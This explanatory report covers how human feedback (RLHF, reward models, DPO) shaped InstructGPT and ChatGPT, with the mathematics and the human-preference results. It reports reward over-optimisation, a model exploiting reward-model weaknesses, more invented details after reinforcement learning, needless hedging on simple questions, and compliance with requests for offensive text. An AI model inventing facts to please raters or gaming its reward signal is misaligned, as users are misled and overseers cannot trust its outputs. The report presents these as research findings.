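# Human feedback in the training of ChatGPT: what it adds and what control it gives people

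## How ChatGPT was trained and where people came in

ChatGPT is a conversational program that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. OpenAI trained this model in two phases. During pretraining, by far the larger phase, the model learned to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus drawn largely from the internet. During post-training, which covers everything afterwards, OpenAI adjusted the model using answers that people wrote for it and people's judgements of its own answers. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people would probably rate highly.

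OpenAI has credited RLHF with making its models more useful and reliable, and has described the resulting models as trained "with humans in the loop". Experiments can measure usefulness, but the phrase "humans in the loop" is ambiguous. People use it both for shaping how a system behaves in general and for having a say in what it does on a particular occasion, and a person can do the first without the second.

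The fullest public account of the method is about InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI announced ten months before ChatGPT and later called ChatGPT's sibling.

### What a base model does with a request

Researchers call the model that pretraining produces the base model. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes how such a model produces text. It predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens so far, and repeats this to build a completion one token at a time. The procedure doesn't treat a request differently from any other text. An answer is a plausible continuation of a question, but so is another question, because the web contains many exam papers and lists of exercises.

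In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 is a base model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It replied with three more requests for stories, about a child who wants to know all about the games of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. This is a rather good continuation, because it reads like a teacher's list of writing exercises and keeps to the theme, but it isn't the story they requested. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after post-training, began the story, in which the frog is lost and exhausted and goes looking for a time machine.

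The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate their point, but they did not select among the outputs. They say GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting. In a companion example, they asked what a list in a short piece of code was for, and GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. They report that GPT-3 does answer that question about half the time. So the base model already had at least some of the ability but did not reliably use it when asked.

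People who used GPT-3 learned to work around this by writing the opening of a document that would naturally continue with what they wanted, instead of asking for it. Ouyang and colleagues list schematic examples. One is a list of baby names for a boy, with two names filled in and the third left blank. Another gives a difficult passage, then a sentence in which a parent claims to have rephrased it for a second grader, ending at a colon so that the model will supply the rephrased version. This can work well, but it takes skill, and most people would rather just ask.

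### The stages of InstructGPT's training

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers for training. It found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. OpenAI calls these workers labelers, and this report calls them raters. The researchers chose them with a screening test, wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. In the instructions for producing training data, the researchers ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness.

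Pretraining came first and used text that people had written for other purposes. Nobody rated the model's output at this stage.

The next stage was supervised fine-tuning. Raters read prompts and wrote good answers to them, called demonstrations, and OpenAI trained the model further to imitate them. Raters also wrote most of the early prompts, because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions that OpenAI could collect. In early 2021, OpenAI put a first model trained on this material into its API, the service developers use to send text to its models. Customers who tried that model in a web page called the Playground then supplied real instructions for the later stages. They saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed.

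The demonstrations were mostly short. Half of those for prompts that raters had written were 18 tokens or fewer, perhaps a dozen words. Multiplying the average lengths by the counts in the paper gives roughly 600,000 tokens for all the demonstrations, including those that OpenAI set aside for validation, or about as much text as five ordinary novels. This total overstates the variety, because the researchers sometimes built several training examples from a single instruction.

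Raters then moved from writing to judging. They saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt, scored each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (such as whether it followed the instruction or contained violent content), and ranked all the answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how well raters would like the answer. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about 33,000 ranked prompts yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped.

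In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the reward model scored all the answers in place of the raters. The model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The algorithm also penalized the model for moving too far from the version trained on demonstrations. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds on about 31,000 prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times. The raters' views on what made a good answer affected this stage only through the reward model's predictions of them.

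| Stage | What raters supplied | Training prompts | Written by raters | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A written answer | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Ouyang and colleagues note that ranking and reinforcement learning can alternate indefinitely, with raters ranking the newest model's answers and a new reward model trained on those rankings. In practice, most of their comparisons were between answers from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and had not yet been trained with the reward model.

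All of this took far less computation than pretraining. The paper reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is the amount a machine computes in a day at a million billion operations a second). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the pretraining figure.

### What changed for ChatGPT

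OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT in a short post instead of a paper. The company said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data, and had started from a model in its newer GPT-3.5 series. For the demonstrations, raters (whom the post calls AI trainers) wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could see model-written suggestions while writing their replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

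To collect the rankings, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It repeated this process several times. The post doesn't include the number of trainers, conversations or rankings, so the InstructGPT numbers are the closest public indication of how much people contributed to ChatGPT.

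Because trainers had model-written suggestions, some sentences in the human demonstrations that ChatGPT learned to imitate may have been written by a model and then accepted or lightly edited by a trainer. The trainer still decided what to keep, but choosing text is a different contribution from writing it. OpenAI did not say how often trainers used the suggestions.

The post also compares the two models' answers to a trick question about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's answer accepted the premise and described him as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's answer pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose this single example, and it can't show that the new conversations caused the difference, because ChatGPT also had a different base model from the InstructGPT models in the paper.

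### What OpenAI and Altman claimed

OpenAI made its main claims about human feedback in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, its announcement of InstructGPT on 27 January 2022. The company said that it used RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and that "fine-tuning language models with humans in the loop" was a powerful tool for improving their safety and reliability. The announcement takes a modest view of how this training works, suggesting that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting alone. OpenAI reasoned that the procedure had little room to teach anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. The compute figures in the InstructGPT paper support the 2% figure, but that figure doesn't settle whether a small amount of training can only bring out existing abilities.

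In March 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a base model can pass tests and contains knowledge but is "not very useful", which he immediately softened to "not easy to use" (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). In his opinion, RLHF works remarkably well with "remarkably little data to make the model more useful". He added that the science of this stage was much less mature than that of pretraining, and he thought RLHF might not be mainly about alignment, meaning getting a system to do what people intend.

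"Little" here means little compared with pretraining, which used a corpus scraped from the web. Tens of thousands of ranked prompts were still a great deal of work for 40 people. Altman also credited ChatGPT's success to "both the RLHF and the interface to it". Because ChatGPT came with a free web page and a chat box, the public's enthusiasm for it is hard to use as evidence about RLHF alone.

### Where the method came from, and what the loop was

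RLHF began outside language, with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs on these tasks by showing people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. The researchers built on earlier work that had learned from human preferences in much simpler settings. They wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise when done well but can't necessarily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Ibarz and colleagues added human demonstrations in 2018, according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). OpenAI researchers used the method for summarising text before they applied it to instructions in general.

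In the 2017 system, the program acted, a person compared clips of its recent behaviour, the reward model updated, and the program's behaviour changed in response, all within a single training run. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons during learning improved performance and kept the program from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. InstructGPT's training had much less of this back-and-forth because so many of its comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. ChatGPT's several iterations restored some of it, though OpenAI did not say how many there were or how much they mattered.

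Even a tight loop of this kind ends when training does. Raters influence the model's general habits before the public uses it, but they have no part in any particular answer afterwards. Their influence may be large, but it is the only kind that the phrase "trained with humans in the loop" strictly refers to.

Users can also take part by sending feedback. At ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI asked users to report bad answers and content filter mistakes through the interface, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. Users can comment only on answers they have already received, and OpenAI decides whether to change anything in response. Customers had already contributed to InstructGPT through their prompts. They sent four-fifths of the prompts for which raters ranked answers, and all of the prompts used in reinforcement learning. This meant they largely determined what the models were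 trained on, but they had no say in which answers were considered good.

In its third use, probably the one most people have in mind, the phrase refers to a person who checks what a system produces or does while it is running and can stop it. OpenAI's announcements do not describe anyone checking each ChatGPT answer before it could have an effect. For the API, OpenAI said it would continue to review applications before they went live, filter unsafe completions and monitor for misuse. For ChatGPT, it used its Moderation API, an automatic filter, to warn about or block certain kinds of unsafe content, and it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. That left the user as the only person in a position to check a given answer. A user can easily see whether a story about a frog has begun, but an explanation of unfamiliar code is harder to check. When InstructGPT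 explained the list that GPT-3 had turned into a multiple-choice question, its answer was confident and fluent but, as Ouyang and colleagues note, not quite correct.

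## What human feedback changes in the mathematics of training

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by gradient descent at every stage, including those that used human feedback. Gradient descent is a procedure for making a number smaller. A computer works out how a tiny change to each of the network's parameters would affect the number, moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Researchers call the number a loss if lower is better. If higher is better, they call it an objective, and the computer moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. Human feedback changes which number the computer improves and which text it uses to calculate that number.

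### From predicting text to predicting raters

During pretraining, the loss for each token is

−log π(next token | earlier text)

where π is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the loss is lowest when the model puts high probability on whatever people really wrote. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this loss and only swaps the corpus for the raters' demonstrations.

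The reward model needs a different loss, because a comparison doesn't supply any text to imitate. Let x be a prompt, y⁺ the answer that the rater preferred, y⁻ the other answer, and r(x, y) the reward model's number for an answer. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, which dates from 1952. It converts the gap between two rewards into a predicted chance that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 predicts 50%, a gap of 1 predicts 73% and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. If the reward model predicts 73% and the rater does choose that answer, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chooses the other one, it is 1.31.

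This loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to the reward of every answer would not change it, and a reward of 2 means little by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that the raters' demonstrations averaged 0. They also found that the 6 to 36 comparisons from one ranking overlap too much to count as separate examples. When they shuffled the comparisons from all rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (in effect, memorised its data) in a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from each ranking together.

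The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one underlying reward explains everyone's choices. Pairs of InstructGPT raters agreed about 73% of the time, so raters disagreed in a fair part of the data, and a single number per answer can only average out those differences. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) say the assumption isn't reasonable for data pooled across raters, but they use it for most of their analysis, as nearly everyone does.

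In the last stage, OpenAI trained the language model to increase

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

where E means an average. In the first average, x is a customer's prompt and y is an answer that the model has just generated. π(y | x) is the probability of that whole answer under the model in its current state, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the model as it was before this stage. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if the answer has become more likely. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. This is the KL penalty. In the second average, z is a passage from the pretraining corpus, so this term is the original next-token loss with its sign reversed, and γ sets its weight.

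OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated. So the stage that people most associate with human feedback also involved a good deal of ordinary text prediction. OpenAI added the pretraining examples because models trained without them had become worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. When Ouyang and colleagues instead raised β, the weight on the KL penalty, to 2.0 on the smallest model, a hundred times its usual value, the model still did worse on these tests and its reward fell sharply. A plausible reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term covers text of every kind.

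Gradient descent can't be applied directly to this objective, because an answer is a string of separate tokens and a computer can't calculate how a slight change to a token would change the reward. Reinforcement learning instead estimates by trial how to adjust the parameters, making an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. OpenAI's algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in a single update. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, makes the rater's text more likely and gives every demonstration the same weight.

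### The ideal result of the KL penalty

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a single prompt, write π(y) for the new probability of an answer and π₀(y) for its starting probability. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the model's answers, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which gives

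−β log(π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

Let Z be the total of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and let q(y) be π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) divided by Z, so that the q(y) add up to 1 like any set of probabilities. The average then equals

β log Z − β × (the KL divergence of π from q)

Training can't alter Z, which depends only on the starting model and the rewards. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. So the best possible π is q, or in words,

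new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β), rescaled to add up to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward serves as the evidence.

Suppose that a model can give three answers to a prompt, and that the best of them is rare.

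| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Ideal probability, β = 1 | Ideal probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1 for A, 2.72 for B and 20.1 for C, so the products are 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing each by their total of 2.38 gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the multipliers, and C goes from the most likely of the three to nearly certain. A smaller β therefore gives the raters' preferences more influence relative to the starting model's probabilities. At β = 1, those probabilities still have a large effect. Raters would prefer B to A 73% of the time, yet A remains slightly more likely (0.294 against 0.285) because its starting probability was so much higher.

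### What this implies about elicitation

An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward, because the rule only multiplies. But language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so this case never strictly arises. I think the rule therefore falls well short of proving that human feedback can only bring out abilities (elicitation) and never teach them.

 

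The KL penalty doesn't rule out rare answers either, at least at the strength OpenAI used. Moving from a model's usual answers to one with a starting probability of one in a million adds a penalty of about 13.8β, which is only 0.28 of a unit of reward at β = 0.02. The ideal model could therefore give answers that nobody would have seen from the starting model. Whether that counts as eliciting an ability or teaching one is partly a matter of definition.

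Sampling is a more serious limit. The model generated 256,000 answers during InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, so a kind of answer with a probability of one in ten million would probably never have come up, and the reward model can only score answers that do. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on training models to reason, describes a similar problem with a reward called VeriFree, which produces no learning if the model starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference answer. Training can sometimes reach such answers in steps, if intermediate answers also earn more reward. Imitation doesn't have this problem, because the next-token loss is largest when the model gives the rater's text a low probability. So if feedback training teaches something new, the demonstrations are a more likely source than the rankings. Only experiments can establish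 whether it does.

Actual training may not reach the ideal. At β = 0.02, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, so the ideal model would almost always give the top-scoring answer to each prompt. With about eight attempts per prompt, training had little chance of finding that answer. The rule also treats every answer's probability as separately adjustable, but a network's answers all depend on the same parameters, so making one answer likelier changes many others. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Stopping early may be better, because the reward model only estimates what raters like, and training too hard on it can make answers worse (over-optimisation).

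### What comparisons add to demonstrations

A demonstration gives the model one good answer. Training on it makes other answers less likely, since probabilities add up to 1, but the loss doesn't depend on whether those answers are excellent paraphrases of the demonstration or dangerous falsehoods. In comparisons, raters judge answers that the model produces, including bad ones, so training on these judgements can discourage a specific habit, such as inventing facts.

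People can often judge what they couldn't easily produce, as with the simulated robot's backflip. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

The advantage is limited when a model's answers are very poor and when they are hard to judge. Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, discussed both limits in Arize's interview *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*. Lowe said that demonstrations can shift a model's behaviour drastically, while rankings are better for finer adjustments. If a model writes terrible summaries, ranking them isn't much use, and it makes more sense to show it some good ones first. This fits the rule above, which can only redistribute probability among answers that the model already gives. Ouyang said that judging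 gets harder too as models improve. A contractor might need a very long time to assess a model's review of someone's code, or be unable to do it at all.

Training a reward model on the comparisons, then using it to train the language model, has usually worked better in practice than training the language model on the comparisons directly. The reason isn't obvious. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model can only lose information about the raters' choices, and that generating more answers can't add any. They prove that the two methods lead to the same result under idealised assumptions.

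They tested several explanations by training models to summarise text, using the same optimiser for both routes. The explanation that held up best was that judging is simpler than writing for networks too. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for recognising good summaries from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that do well by that rule. Their evidence comes from one main task and fairly small models, and they claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

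### How much the rankings can specify

K answers can be ranked in K! different orders, which is 24 for four answers and 362,880 for nine. A ranking therefore carries at most log₂(K!) bits of information, or 4.6 bits for four answers and 18.5 for nine. At that limit, InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 rankings could carry at most 19 to 76 kilobytes in total, less than a typical phone photograph. This range is calculated from numbers in the paper and was not published by OpenAI. Counting ties would raise it to about 26 to 94 kilobytes. The true amount is lower, because many of the rankings were partly predictable.

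The demonstrations contained more data. Their roughly 600,000 tokens take up a couple of megabytes as plain text, or perhaps a few hundred kilobytes after good compression.

This bound limits what the labels can specify. A medical education wouldn't fit into 76 kilobytes of rankings, so if InstructGPT answers a medical question well, most of the facts must have come from somewhere else. But the bound doesn't limit how much the labels change the model's behaviour. A single bit can determine whether the model answers a request or continues it as a list of exercises, and that difference would affect almost every response.

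The bound also doesn't limit what a model could learn by practising against a reward. Go programs have learned to beat the best human players from rules that fit on a page and a great deal of self-play. InstructGPT had far less practice, but the example shows why OpenAI's 2% figure doesn't settle whether the training taught the model new abilities or only elicited ones it already had.

### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

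The exact solution also has a practical use. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the ideal model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, so it is very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and the reward model's loss only involves the gap between them, so it cancels. This leaves a loss that contains no separate reward:

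−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

Training a language model directly on this loss is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the example above at β = 1, C became 8.4 times as likely and A fell to 0.42 of its starting probability. The logarithms of those ratios are 2.13 and −0.87, which differ by 3, the same as the gap between the two rewards. DPO can therefore use the language model's own changes in probability in place of a reward model.

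DPO doesn't need the model to generate answers during training, and it gives most weight to the comparisons that the model currently gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did at least as well as PPO at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment. Since DPO uses human comparisons without reinforcement learning, a benefit of "RLHF" may come more from the human feedback than from the reinforcement learning.

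RLHF and DPO share an objective, but they don't always reach the same result. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, they do equally well if the reward model can represent the true rewards and the language model can represent the ideal probabilities. If only the reward model can represent its target, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, and if only the language model can, DPO has the advantage. Limited data can also favour RLHF. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only a few of many features, and learning a reward model first takes far fewer comparisons than DPO.

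*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of how DPO can go wrong even with unlimited, error-free data. Three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and start out equally likely. The model has a single adjustable parameter, and raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Raters usually prefer the first, so DPO raises the parameter, which also makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. With β = 2 and practically no other comparisons, the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. The example proves that this can happen, but not that it happens often in real models, which have billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues also report that a version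 of DPO modified to avoid this problem matched human preferences better than the original on real language models.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue more broadly that the two methods have different objectives whenever the ideal model would still favour an answer that raters like less, as with A and B at β = 1. This seems too strong, because the derivation of DPO only involves changes in probability from the starting model and doesn't require the preferred answer to end up more likely than the other. Shi and colleagues' equivalence result doesn't require this either, and Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF would favour the same disliked answer in such a case. Their argument does identify a weakness that both methods share. Each uses a comparison to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, but if the other started far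 enough ahead, the trained model can still give it more often.

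## Experiments in which people compared models with and without feedback training

The most direct way to test whether feedback training helps is to show people answers from models with and without it and ask which they prefer. Researchers usually report the result as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer. A win rate of 50% means people have no overall preference.

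### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested feedback training on a single task, summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit. Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers first trained models to imitate these summaries. Paid raters then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers used the comparisons for RLHF, much as OpenAI later did with InstructGPT.

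Raters compared each model's summary of a Reddit post with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 43% of the time when it came from a supervised model ten times as large. A model that imitated Reddit users perfectly would score 50%, so the supervised model came fairly close to the limit of imitation, and the much smaller model trained with feedback exceeded it.

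The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, so raters may have preferred them for their length. When the researchers corrected for length, these models' win rates fell by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave that model's summaries an overall score of 7 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit users.

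Feedback on summaries of Reddit posts alone also improved the model's summaries of news articles, so it had learned something about summarising in general. In OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters scored the larger model's news summaries above the human-written reference summaries, again after a correction for length.

The experiment doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of raters' time than demonstrations. The supervised models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the comparisons came from raters whom OpenAI had trained and paid. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge they could not afford the natural control, a model trained on an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Part of the gap between 43% and 61% could therefore come from the greater care that went into collecting the comparisons.

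### InstructGPT against GPT-3

InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, which covered many more tasks than summarising Reddit posts. About 57% of their requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering.

Ouyang and colleagues divided the prompts by customer account, so the test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They compared four kinds of model:

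- GPT-3 as pretraining left it.
- GPT-3 with a prefix added to each request, including a few worked examples, to put it in the mood for following instructions.
- GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.
- InstructGPT, which had also been through reinforcement learning on the raters' rankings.

Each kind of model came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. For the main results, raters compared every model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model, which the researchers chose as the baseline because it ranked near the middle.

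Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The researchers also compared the largest InstructGPT with other individual models, all with 175 billion parameters. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Opponent | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with the added prefix | 71 ± 4% |
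| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning | 73.4 ± 2% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |

FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and translation, rewritten as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each and compared the resulting models with one trained on roughly 13,000 of its own demonstrations. The FLAN model won only 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. Evidently it also mattered that the training examples resembled what customers asked for, which gave OpenAI's own models an advantage because the test used customers' prompts.

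Raters also answered narrower questions about each response. InstructGPT more often obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and less often attempted the wrong task. These judgements depend less on taste than an overall preference does, so they are good evidence that the model had become easier to direct.

The training behind these gains took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size would. The win rates support this. Raters preferred the small model, which did what they asked more often than the largest GPT-3, but it remained weaker in other respects. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common-sense reasoning, it scored 56% and the largest GPT-3 scored 79%, both with worked examples in the prompt. On DROP, where questions about a passage require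 some counting or arithmetic, it scored 24 and GPT-3 scored 35.

### What prompting, demonstrations and rankings each added

Plain GPT-3 did worst. Adding the prefix improved it noticeably, training on demonstrations worked better than the prefix, and reinforcement learning on the rankings worked better still. This order is clear, but how much each step contributed is harder to work out.

Prompting accounts for a good deal of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's at odds of about 5.7 to 1, and adding a prefix to GPT-3's prompts cut those odds to about 2.4 to 1. Two of the researchers held a competition to find a good prefix, which took each of them only an hour. They kept the prefix whose answers scored highest on the reward model, so the raters' preferences gave GPT-3 some help too.

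The contribution of the demonstrations is the least certain, because the results conflict. InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73.4% of the time and GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time, which suggests that demonstrations added little beyond what a good prompt achieves. But raters scored the FLAN and T0 models about level with prefixed GPT-3, and the supervised model beat FLAN and T0 at least 70% of the time, which suggests that demonstrations added a lot.

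These win rates are inconsistent with one another under the Bradley–Terry model, on which reward models are based. In that model, the odds from successive comparisons can be multiplied. InstructGPT beat the supervised model at 2.8 to 1, and the supervised model beat the FLAN model at 2.4 to 1, so InstructGPT should have beaten the FLAN model at about 6.5 to 1, or 87% of the time. The measured figure was 78%. The same calculation for T0 gives 88%, but the measured figure was 79%. A direct win rate is a sound measure of the two models compared, but these win rates can't be reliably combined to calculate the result for another pair.

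The most precise figure, 73.4%, is for the step from demonstrations to rankings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rankings. Reinforcement learning used only customers' prompts, while raters had written most of the prompts for the demonstrations, so reinforcement learning also gave the model far more practice on the kind of request in the test. The two models also had slightly different starting points. The supervised model had gone through the demonstrations 16 times, while the model that began reinforcement learning had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. As with the Reddit summaries, the comparison didn't include a model trained on demonstrations that had cost as much as the rankings.

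OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT broke down some other results by stage, combining the three model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing invented information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

Demonstrations produced most of the improvement in suitability, so teaching a model to behave roughly like an assistant may need little more than examples. The first row, on closed-domain tasks, is more surprising. In these tasks, such as summarising a text, the model should use only the information it has been given. OpenAI's main claim was that InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3. The paper reported 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3, while the announcement gave InstructGPT's figure as 17%. But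 the supervised model invented information in only 8% of its answers. Reinforcement learning on the rankings undid part of the improvement from the demonstrations, yet raters still preferred the resulting model.

A likely reason is that the demonstrations were mostly very short, and a model that writes only a few words has little opportunity to make things up. One set of sample answers fits this explanation. The prompt asked for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini that gave almost no quantities. GPT-3 answered with an instruction to bake the dish. The rater's demonstration simply named nine ingredients. InstructGPT's list specified eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and eight ounces of mushrooms, which made it more convincing but less faithful, since those amounts did not come from the recipe.

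### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

TruthfulQA, the last row of the table, consists of questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions. The whole gain on this test came with reinforcement learning. By automatic grading, 69% of the largest InstructGPT's answers were truthful and informative, against 25% of GPT-3's. But two of the test's creators pointed out that automatic grading overstated the gains, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvements in the human ratings as "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT was slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

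InstructGPT also made mistakes that the feedback may have encouraged or failed to prevent. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. The model also sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they think the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

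The researchers also gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them unpleasant, and had an automatic service score the toxicity of the continuations. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, the largest InstructGPT averaged 0.196 and GPT-3 averaged 0.233. Without that request, the scores were nearly the same (0.234 and 0.231). Human ratings confirmed both results. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. The feedback had made the model follow instructions more closely, whether they asked for respectful or offensive language. OpenAI also found no significant change in how often answers to customers' prompts contained sexual or violent content or denigrated a protected class. Such answers were rare from both models.

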